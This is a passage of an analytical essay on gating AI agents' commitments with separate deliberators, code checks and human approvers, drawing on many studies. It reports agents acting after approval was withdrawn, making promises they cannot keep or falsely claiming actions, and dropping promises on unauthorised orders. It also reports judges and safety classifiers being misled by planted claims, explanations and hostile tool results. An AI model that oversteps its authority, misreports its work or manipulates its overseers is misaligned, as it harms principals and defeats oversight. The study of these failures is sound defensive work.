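A well-informed actor might notice that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that changed records on test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

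| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the other runs.)

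The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most models seldom used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 of 36 runs after the change, and no other model checked in more than half. The first column, where agents received no signal, includes some changes they had no way to detect. But even where their ordinary tools would have revealed the change, every model went ahead in more than half the cases.

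Even an actor that checks the facts carefully can check them before they change. In a separate test with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, the owner changed the facts after the model had requested an action but before the software carried it out, so the model had no turn in which to notice. LangChain performed all 28 of these actions, while a version with the added check blocked every one.

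### Code to enforce, a model to judge

All of these checks are comparisons, such as whether two texts match or whether an approval has expired. Ordinary code makes them the same way every time, and a persuasive message cannot change the result. But no simple comparison can establish whether the price is sensible or the penalty clause acceptable.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) build this distinction into a design for agents. They use "gate" for any check written in code, and "judge" for a model that answers questions code cannot settle. The judge has authority because a program enforces its verdict, and the design does not assume that the model is reliable. They require the verdict to come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and to be binding rather than advisory. Asking the purchasing agent to review its own contract fails the first requirement, and sending it a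 critic's comments to consider fails the second.

They also limit the number of rejections, after which the agent must stop and report which check it failed. Without a limit, an actor could keep resubmitting a bad commitment and may eventually get it approved by chance. If a deliberator wrongly approves a bad contract 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts is approved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

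Afoud and Wu tried part of the design in 47 runs on five questions that required an agent to combine facts from several paragraphs. Checks written in code rejected work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. Judges that reviewed answers rejected work three times, one of which led to a different, passing answer. Another judge reviewed five plans and rejected them all because they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. A deliberator could make the same error by rejecting every contract that does not guarantee a good outcome.

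These figures come from a small model whose mistakes were often as basic as giving no answer, so they do not show that code would catch most bad commitments. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. AllPath is an agent that trades simulated money at live market prices and proposes changes to its own trading strategies. Code blocks a change if someone has edited the strategy since the agent drafted the change, or if the change would expand the agent's own authority. Approval links work once and expire after 24 hours. For two and a half weeks, the operator also reviewed the agent's proposals. The code rejected none of them, while the operator approved four and vetoed two because of disagreements about the market. Six decisions by one person are thin evidence, but the two vetoes are the kind of correction that requires judgement. The gate can ensure that the deliberator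 approved a contract, but it will still sign a bad contract if the deliberator approved it.

### Commitments that never reach the gate

An actor without the credentials to commit can still make a promise, because it has to exchange messages with the supplier to negotiate, and any of those messages could contain one. Liu tested a code check on binding steps with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The check cut breaches of authority from 12% to 2% of negotiations and eliminated deals worse than the client's limit. But the model revealed confidential information in 57% of negotiations with the check and 54% without it. The check did not reduce these leaks because it did not read messages, and it would miss an informal promise for the same reason.

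Removing an agent's power to do something does not reliably stop it from promising to do it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as an action that one party owes another once some condition holds, within some period, unless released from it. A commitment is *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. The researchers gave chatbots without tools 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder the next morning. Four small open-weight models failed in 46% of their replies, usually by promising an action they couldn't carry out and sometimes by claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4%.

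An actor that tells the supplier "we'll sign on Friday" is in a similar position, because it cannot sign. Taking away its credential may therefore leave it making promises it cannot keep, while the supplier relies on them.

If the deliberator then rejects the contract, the promise remains. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues adopt, only the supplier, someone it names or someone authorised by the governing policy can release the company from it. When a colleague with no right to cancel a promise told the assistant to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, mostly without asking the person they had made the promise to. An actor might likewise treat the deliberator's rejection as cancelling the promise, and stop replying to a supplier that has already reserved its furnaces. Both models asked first when given a paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise, and developers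 could similarly instruct an actor to tell the supplier about a rejection and ask for a release.

A public declaration can also bind the company through its reputation, as Schelling noted. Designers can put the company's public channels behind the gate, but the supplier can still publish a private email.

The actor can also commit the company through a series of small steps, each harmless by itself. Suppose the steel contract is worth $80,000 to the company and a rival's offer is worth $100,000. A deliberator that saw both would reject the contract. But the actor favours the first supplier and lets the rival's offer lapse, which leaves a next best option worth $60,000. The deliberator then compares $80,000 with $60,000 and correctly approves the contract. It could have reached a different verdict on different facts, but the actor determined the outcome by letting the better offer lapse.

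A reviewer might also give too much weight to money already spent, but this is a separate problem and perhaps an avoidable one. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, to advise an executive who wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly since an earlier investment. The model never supported the plan in 500 trials. When two copies of the model discussed such an investment as equals, they put more into the failing division in 99% of trials. An independent adviser may therefore resist sunk costs better than a partner in the decision. But in the steel example the better offer has gone, so there is no sunk-cost bias to resist.

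Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a related problem in data sharing. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests like this, along with some that were visibly at fault. They approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw only a short description, and still approved 32.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log.

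### Earlier reviews, limits on messages and notices

The obvious answer to small steps is to review them sooner. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on designing transactions for agents, describes the trade-off: a later check has more behaviour to inspect but may come too late to prevent irreversible damage. For the steel contract, the deliberator could review the negotiating plan at the start and again before any rival offer lapses. The second review requires designers to count letting an offer lapse as an act that needs approval, even though the agent does nothing.

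Code can help by tracking the combined effect of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one. It detected 89% of the violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5%. A similar monitor for purchasing could add up deposits and cancelled alternatives and trigger a review when the total passed a limit. It would miss any consequence that nobody had thought to record, such as a rival's growing impatience.

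An early approval can also go out of date. In some of Liu's negotiations, the client tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the deals the models made afterwards met only the old limit. Early reviews therefore cannot replace the final check.

Designers can deal with informal promises by restricting what the actor writes. The strictest method lets it send only forms with fields for price, quantity and date, which code can check. But the actor then loses the ability to explain or persuade, which is much of the reason for using a language model. A milder method has another model read each message before it goes out.

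Tang and colleagues tested this milder method. Their checker flagged replies that contained empty promises or false claims of action, and the original model rewrote them. For the small models without tools, the failure rate fell from 46% to about 3%, according to the checker's own labels. The checker caught 92% of the replies that human annotators marked as failed, but about three in ten of its alarms were false. Its first stage, which looks for any promise about the future, found one in only 69% of the replies where the annotators did. A filter for negotiation messages would have to detect any promise, which is the harder task, because a promise the company could keep may bind it as firmly as one it couldn't. The supplier would also have reason to coax the actor into wording that the filter did not recognise.

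Telling the models what they could not do was easier but less effective, and lowered the failure rate to 25%. It would still make sense to tell the actor that it has no authority to bind the company.

The company can tell the supplier the same thing. It could state at the start of the negotiation, and again in every offer, that nothing binds it until it sends a signed approval from a named address. This notice gives the supplier less reason to rely on the actor's promises and a way to check whether a commitment is real. It works only if the company follows it, because if the company routinely honours whatever the actor says, the supplier will learn to ignore the notice, and in some legal systems a court might too. The notice may also change how the supplier bargains. It doesn't address the company's own small steps, since a rival's offer lapses on the same day regardless of the notice.

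## Choosing the deliberator and what it sees

Taking the credential away from the actor achieves little if the deliberator starts out just as inclined to sign. The third premise of the argument for separation is that the deliberator does not share the actor's pre-decision. Whether this is true depends on who or what deliberates, and on what the designers let it read before it decides.

### Five candidates for the role

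| Deliberator | What it protects against | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the actor's model | Leniency towards its own decisions, and the influence of a long negotiation | Mistakes and biases built into the model |
| Another developer's model | Some errors peculiar to the actor's model | Errors common to similar models, and anything outside its own knowledge |
| A panel of models | One member's oversight | Errors that most members make |
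| A person | Some errors common to language models, and facts that never reached the files | Details, when tired or hurried |
| Fixed rules | Persuasion, and breaches of exact limits | Anything for which nobody wrote a rule |

A fresh copy has the same training as the actor but has not seen its conversation, and this difference can affect its judgement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate how risky or correct an action was. The models rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one coding test, ratings from a new conversation separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the code in the same response that produced it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. Telling a model that it had written the code made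 little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself. More reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

It is less clear that a fresh copy finds more mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh review could be due to chance.

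In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song then added reviewers from other developers. One review by a fresh copy of Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by fresh copies of Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work. These figures are rough because a program matched the reported errors to the planted ones, and Song could not check the Opus records against the model's raw output.

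Outside reviewers also raised 1,995 false alarms, and in 136 of them they appear to have reported a real tool or feature as non-existent. A deliberator might likewise reject a contract because it names a product newer than the deliberator's training data.

Designers can combine several kinds of deliberator. Fixed rules can check exact limits, a capable model from another developer can judge the rest, and a person can handle the cases that the model refers to them.

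### Reading the actor's case

An actor seeking approval will usually explain why the contract is a good idea, and even a bare recommendation can influence a model that reads it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes the models also saw a note giving the score of a supposed earlier attempt. The researchers had drawn that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, by up to 0.7 points.

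Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these labels when it judged from scratch, but only 11% when it could see the old label. In a second set, seeing a wrong label changed 17 of 167 correct verdicts to match it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and a warning to ignore the earlier result helped with these labels but not in a scoring task. The direct safeguard is to withhold the earlier result from the deliberating model.

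A false claim may mislead even a deliberator that can check the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that judged other agents' finished work and could run code or query databases. The researchers added one false statement, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently found it incomplete (or complete). This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, but still failed the work.

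In at least two thirds of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. An actor's request should therefore ask whether the penalty clause is acceptable, not state that it is. On four of the five datasets, though, it was easier to make the judges fail good work than pass bad work. An actor seeking approval is pushing for a pass, the harder result to get, so its influence may be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

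Even a plain explanation can sway a model's judgment. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 29.7% of those with a plain one. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as the plain explanations. The models also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%.

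Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the models had become worse at judging or just more lenient. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers rejected and *C* the share of correct answers rejected. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*C*)

measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from correct ones, and

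*c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*C*)]

measures its reluctance to accept an answer. With the average rates above, *d′* goes from about 0.54 to 0.61 and *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The models had become more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell good ones from bad. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Leniency is especially dangerous in a deliberator, because a wrongly approved contract may be impossible to undo.

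A recommendation can also change the reasons a reviewer gives. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave older language models the score that human experts had assigned to each of 98 health research papers. This correct advice made the models' scores more accurate. When the supplied score corrected a model's score, the balance of praise and criticism in the review usually shifted too. Someone reading only the review could not tell that the supplied score had shaped it. The reviews also covered most of the experts' reasons for a higher score but few of their reasons for a lower one.

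Stronger models may be harder to influence. According to *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a reasoning model that checks another model's answer may work out its own support for the answer and discount the explanation it receives. This protects it from bad arguments, but good arguments from the actor might have no effect either.

### How auto mode limits what the approver sees

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), a second model handles the approvals, and Anthropic had to choose what that model should see.

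Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning in writing. If it still refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

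The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

Anthropic compared this with other inputs. When the classifier also saw the agent's prose and the tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen version still let through 17% of a small set of dangerous actions from real sessions. It also cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up, for example when the agent cancels a job that the user never named.

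Auto mode's classifier mainly has to decide whether the user authorised an action. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, and the classifier can work that out from the request and the command. A purchasing agent has usually been told to find a deal, so its deliberator has to decide whether this particular deal is good. The user's request and a signing command contain almost nothing that would help it decide.

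Much of the evidence for that decision is in the tool results, including the supplier's quotes, its delivery record and its behaviour in the negotiation. The actor's notes may hold the only explanation of why it accepted a worse penalty clause for a lower price. Some evidence from a different task suggests that hiding such notes does harm. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models needed to see an agent's reasoning to locate the step where it went wrong.

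A deliberator that has to read the supplier's messages can still limit what it takes from them. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates trusted material, which comes from the user and the operator, from external material, which the agent reads while it works. Trusted material must authorise the type of action and its target, while external material can only fill in details. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice can supply the amount but cannot redirect the payment to account C. Anything the agent writes after reading external material, including its reasoning, also counts as external.

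In a negotiation, a supplier's email can establish the supplier's asking price, but not that the buyer now wants to deal only with that supplier. Yan and colleagues trained their controller on outcomes instead of programming this rule into it. On four security tasks, none of which was a negotiation, no competing defence did better at both stopping attacks and letting legitimate work continue.

### Terms first, proposal second

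Designers can also control the order in which the deliberator reads. If it decides what an acceptable contract would look like before it sees the actor's proposal, the proposal cannot shape its standards. A staged review could work as follows:

1. Ordinary code collects original documents on the aims of the *principal* (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts), its needs, the market and any rival offers. It labels each document with its source and leaves out the actor's summaries.
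2. The deliberator writes down the terms it would accept, the conditions under which it would refuse, and the best alternative to signing. Code saves this list.
3. The deliberator receives the exact text of the proposal and the correspondence with the supplier. It checks each term against the list and cites the documents it relies on.
4. Once it has recorded the results, it reads the actor's argument. It can change a result only by naming a fact or trade-off it had missed, and code records the change.

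The closest system built so far seems to be *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checks finished computing tasks. One model writes the acceptance criteria from the task and a description of the starting state. This model doesn't see what the agent did or claims to have achieved, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given. A second model looks for a bad result that would meet all the criteria and a good result that would fail one. Other models propose checks, run them and review the evidence, and ordinary code computes the verdict.

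Sun and colleagues tested a method that ranks attempts using criteria written in advance. They used 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded attempts that included both successes and failures. The method ranked a successful attempt first, sometimes tied with others, on 30 of the tasks. A method in which the same model scored the transcripts did so on 24. The two methods differ in many ways, so the criteria written in advance may explain only part of the improvement.

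Evidence also suggests that judges who form a view first do not always keep it. Cai and colleagues had some judges solve the question themselves before assessing the answer, and found this gave limited and inconsistent protection against plausible explanations. A staged review leaves a written list that code can compare with the verdict, which should make it harder for the deliberator to drop a condition unnoticed. Nobody appears to have tested such a review on strategic commitments.

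The deliberator probably shouldn't plan the whole negotiation again. The technical report *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating agents, warns that a checker that solves the entire problem again may add new errors. The team's checkers instead receive one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement it must meet, much as in the third step above.

The list may still omit something important or rule out a good offer that nobody expected, such as free storage in return for a longer contract. The fourth step lets the actor point out such errors, but also exposes the deliberator to persuasion. The file will also lack any rival offer that the actor never sought or has let lapse.

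### More than yes and no

Suppose the deliberator finds good evidence that prices will rise and good evidence that they will fall. If it can only approve or reject, it has to pick a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, June 2026) studied a similar problem in fact-checking. Models read a claim and the evidence about it, then chose from four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. The dataset's correct verdict for 150 of the claims was "conflicting".

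A panel of three models picked a side on 89% of these claims when "conflicting", the right verdict, was not among the options, and on 19% when it was. Four newer models, tested individually, picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims when the instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of it, and on 59% to 64% when the instructions described each verdict only briefly.

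The models could often identify the conflict. When Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and quoted passages from both sides. When it had to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict, it picked a side on 27 claims instead of 44. For 18 of those 27, its list included evidence against the side it picked. It also labelled more of the clear-cut claims as conflicting, 20% instead of 9%.

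These error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims, and they never both judged the same claim to be conflicting. A model can also list evidence on both sides and reasonably find one side stronger. Even so, a deliberator should have to explain why it set aside evidence it listed.

A majority vote can hide one model's dissent. Xu examined 27 conflicting claims on which the three-model panel had picked a side. In 13 of them, two models had outvoted a third that declined to pick one. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the outcome reduced the panel's error rate on conflicting claims from 19% to 10%, but also reduced its accuracy on clear-cut claims from 78% to 67%. When a commitment is hard to undo, letting one dissenting model stop it may be worth the additional unnecessary delays.

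Each of the deliberator's four verdicts should lead to a different next step:

- *Approve* means that the evidence shows every required condition to be met, so the gate can sign.
- *Amend* means that a change to the text would fix a failed condition, so the actor takes the change to the supplier.
- *Defer* means that an important fact is missing or in dispute.
- *Reject* means that no realistic change would fix the problem, or that an alternative is better.

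Each deferral should include the reason for it. Someone can find a missing fact, but as Xu points out, more searching does not settle a conflict when the evidence on both sides is already available. In that case, a person may have to decide, or the parties may be able to write a contract that works either way. An offer may lapse during a deferral, so each deferral also needs a deadline and someone responsible for it.

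Ordinary code can compute the verdict from the deliberator's findings on each condition. The deliberator then cannot ignore its own findings, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Wang's poker experiment, and approve a contract after recording a failed condition. Sun and colleagues also treat a crashed check as no evidence, so that a technical failure cannot become an approval. The deliberator could still record a condition as met when it isn't, and the code would not detect the error.

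### A five-year exclusive contract

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles buys 40,000 battery packs a year at a market price of $330 each. Its agent has negotiated a five-year exclusive contract at a fixed price of $300. The company would have to buy at least 36,000 packs a year and could not leave early. The agent asks for permission to sign and attaches a memo in which it estimates the saving at $6 million.

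The deliberator is a model from another developer. Before it sees the contract or the memo, it reads the board's purchasing policy, which forbids the company to depend on one supplier for more than two years without a right to leave. It also reads the sales forecast, in which demand could fall to 30,000 packs a year, and two market forecasts, one with pack prices staying at $330 and the other with them falling by 8% a year. It is also shown a rival supplier's offer of a two-year contract at $310 without exclusivity, open until the end of the month.

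From these documents the deliberator writes four conditions. Then it sees the contract.

| Condition written in advance | What the proposal offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum purchase of at most 30,000 packs a year | 36,000 packs | Fails, but a lower minimum would fix it |
| At most two years' exclusivity, or a right to leave | Five years and no right to leave | Fails, but a right to leave would fix it |
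| Independent evidence that the supplier can make 40,000 packs a year | An email in which the supplier says that it can | Missing |
| A lower cost than the alternatives under both price forecasts | $300 for five years | Depends on the forecast |

The first condition matters because if the company needed only 30,000 packs in a year, it would still have to pay $1.8 million for 6,000 packs it could not use.

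The price is harder to judge. The memo's $6 million saving is correct if the market price stays at $330, since the company would save $30 on each of 200,000 packs. If prices fall by 8% a year, the market price in the fifth year will be about $236, and the contract will cost about $3.7 million more than buying on the market. But if the company can leave after two years, it will have saved about $1.3 million by then even if prices fall, and can leave before the contract becomes a bad deal. The change that the board's policy requires would therefore make the contract acceptable under either forecast.

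The deliberator now reads the agent's memo. The agent writes that the supplier has promised the company priority in a shortage, but the contract contains no such clause, so the deliberator adds one to its list of changes. The agent also warns that the supplier will withdraw its offer on Friday. The deadline affects how quickly the company must act but does not improve the terms.

Code returns "amend" because changes to the text would fix the failed conditions. It lists the lower minimum, the right to leave after two years and the priority clause, and flags the still-missing evidence of the supplier's capacity. The supplier accepts the changes and provides an independent audit of its factory, but raises the price to $305.

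The new draft needs a new verdict. At $305, the first two years would cost $400,000 less than the rival's offer, and about $900,000 less than buying on the market if prices fall. The audit shows the factory can make 60,000 packs a year. All four conditions now hold, so code returns "approve" and the gate signs the draft. If the supplier had refused to include a right to leave, the verdict would have been "reject", and the company could still have accepted the rival's offer before the end of the month.

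## When the deliberator is shallow too

The deliberator in the battery example wrote its conditions first, checked each one and let code compute the verdict. A real deliberator will usually be a language model like the actor, so it might go through the same steps without them affecting the verdict. A third model could check whether the deliberator had really deliberated, but the same doubt would apply to that model and to any model that checked it. This is the regress objection to the last premise of the argument for separation, that the verdict depends on the deliberator's reasoning.

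### What a second look has to achieve

The regress doesn't defeat the proposal, because the proposal doesn't need a model whose reasoning is certain to be genuine. A company needs a reviewer that stops enough bad commitments to justify the good ones it blocks and the time it takes, and a fallible reviewer can do that.

A deliberator may also judge better than an actor of equal ability, for two reasons. It did not write the plan, and Khullar and colleagues found that models rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier output. Its task is also narrower. The actor has to find a supplier, choose a strategy and keep the negotiation going, while the deliberator only has to decide whether one document meets a list of conditions.

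A reviewer that stays out of the negotiation knows less about it, but this may matter less than it seems. In one forecasting task, devising a plan gave a model no detectable advantage in judging it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose small experiments based on recent papers about language processing and forecast whether each would pass a threshold the model had set. Across 415 experiments, the forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh instance of the same model that saw only the paper and the registered plans.

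The narrow question is easier, which may make the deliberator's reasoning more perfunctory. *Reasoning Theater* found that models tend to have the answers to easy questions before they reason. That would do little harm if the quick answers were right. Researchers can check whether they are by counting how many bad requests a reviewer catches, and some of the most detailed counts come from coding agents.

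### People who approve requests

People can also approve things without thinking, so a human deliberator may not end the regress, even though the evidence about pre-decided reasoning concerns language models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a second model approves a coding agent's actions, would become the default on most of its individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes the tests behind the decision, reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed.

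Neither figure proves that anyone was careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 97% of all requests. People may also reject a plan just because they dislike the approach. Someone has to plant a dangerous request to find out whether users would notice it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

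Using both reviewers would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, 943 instead of 937. Auto mode let through 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the set-up may have understated how carefully people review commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when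 it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

For a company designing a gate, the fall from 17% to 5% may be the most useful result. A manager who considers two contracts a month may pay more attention to each than a programmer who sees a hundred requests a day, and the figures for plans suggest that people do engage with some kinds of request. If the company also sends every trivial purchase to that manager, the manager may have too little attention left for the steel contract, or may find a way to stop the requests. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

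### When a reasoning stage lets more through

Auto mode is a model deliberator. Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode's quick one-word filter alone and for the filter followed by the stage that reasons in writing. The table shows the results from March 2026. An overreaching action is one that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Filter followed by reasoning |
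|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. This is partly because it receives only the actions that the filter has blocked, so it can release those but cannot stop any that the filter passed. Adding it can therefore never reduce the misses or increase the wrong blocks, however well the model reasons. The instruction also changes, from blocking when in doubt to reasoning carefully, so these results do not show that reasoning by itself makes a model lenient.

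The second stage separated ordinary actions from overreaching ones fairly well. It released about 95% of the ordinary actions that the filter had wrongly blocked and about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. That 11% is about five actions, because the test contained only 52 overreaching ones.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common bad requests are. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the reasoning stage prevents about 780 wrong blocks for each additional miss, which most programmers would accept. If the same error rates held for contracts and one proposal in ten were bad, the reasoning stage would prevent only about seven wrong rejections for each additional bad contract. A company should accept that trade only if signing a bad contract costs it less than seven needless rejections.

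A gate for commitments could instead require both stages to approve. The reasoning stage could then only add rejections. At auto mode's error rates, the gate would let through at most 6.6% of bad proposals but wrongly block at least 8.5% of good ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as the agent being about to delete something or overwrite a shared record of changes. It then looked for the user's consent and accepted something that resembled it, without checking what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared record, and a user who approves one risky action has not approved the next. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

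A deliberator could make the same mistake with the steel contract. It might recognise that three years without a right to leave is risky, then find an email in which the finance director asks the agent to get the steel sorted out this week. The email shows that the director wants steel soon, but it doesn't mention the length of the contract. If the deliberator treats the email as consent to the three-year term, it will approve the contract despite having correctly identified the reason to reject it.

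Better information later reduced the misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised artificial attacks on auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the systems it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Across Apollo's tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

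### How a review changes the actor

All these error rates are based on the assumption that the actor's proposals stay the same, but an actor that expects a review may make different ones. A person may check figures less carefully when they know a colleague will check them too. A model could behave similarly if its instructions mention the deliberator, or if it was rewarded for speed in training while a reviewer was left to catch its mistakes.

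An actor may become more careless when it expects a review. Let *b* be the share of its proposals that are bad when it works alone, and *b′* the share when it expects a review. If the deliberator misses a fraction *m* of the bad proposals, the share of proposals that become bad commitments changes from *b* to *m* × *b′*. The review therefore increases the share of bad commitments once *b′*/*b* exceeds 1/*m*.

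A weak deliberator can be worse than none if the actor relies on it and makes more bad proposals as a result. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, so bad proposals would have to become about nine times as common before a reviewer that good made matters worse. With a reviewer like the human testers, who missed 86.4%, an increase of 16% would be enough. These thresholds assume that the additional bad proposals are no easier to catch than the others.

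Review can also make people more careful. Psychologists use the word *accountability* for the expectation that one will have to justify a judgement to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. People tend to examine their own reasoning more critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards that view. If they have already decided, they tend to put their effort into defending the decision.

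*Do the Right Thing* tested accountability on professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In a review of later work, Hall (2015) likewise says that accountability can weaken or strengthen biases, and cites a suggestion that too much of it can do harm, as can too little.

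Models may not respond to an audience as people do, but designers could test whether the same precautions help. They could tell the actor at the start of the negotiation that it will have to justify any contract, so that it does not choose one first and look for a defence later. They could also ask it to explain how it compared the alternatives, as well as why its choice is good.

Keeping the deliberator's preferences hidden is harder. In the battery example, the actor received a list of the changes that would win approval, and it needed that list to negotiate. But an actor that files many requests will gradually learn which arguments succeed, and may start writing to persuade the deliberator instead of looking for a good contract.

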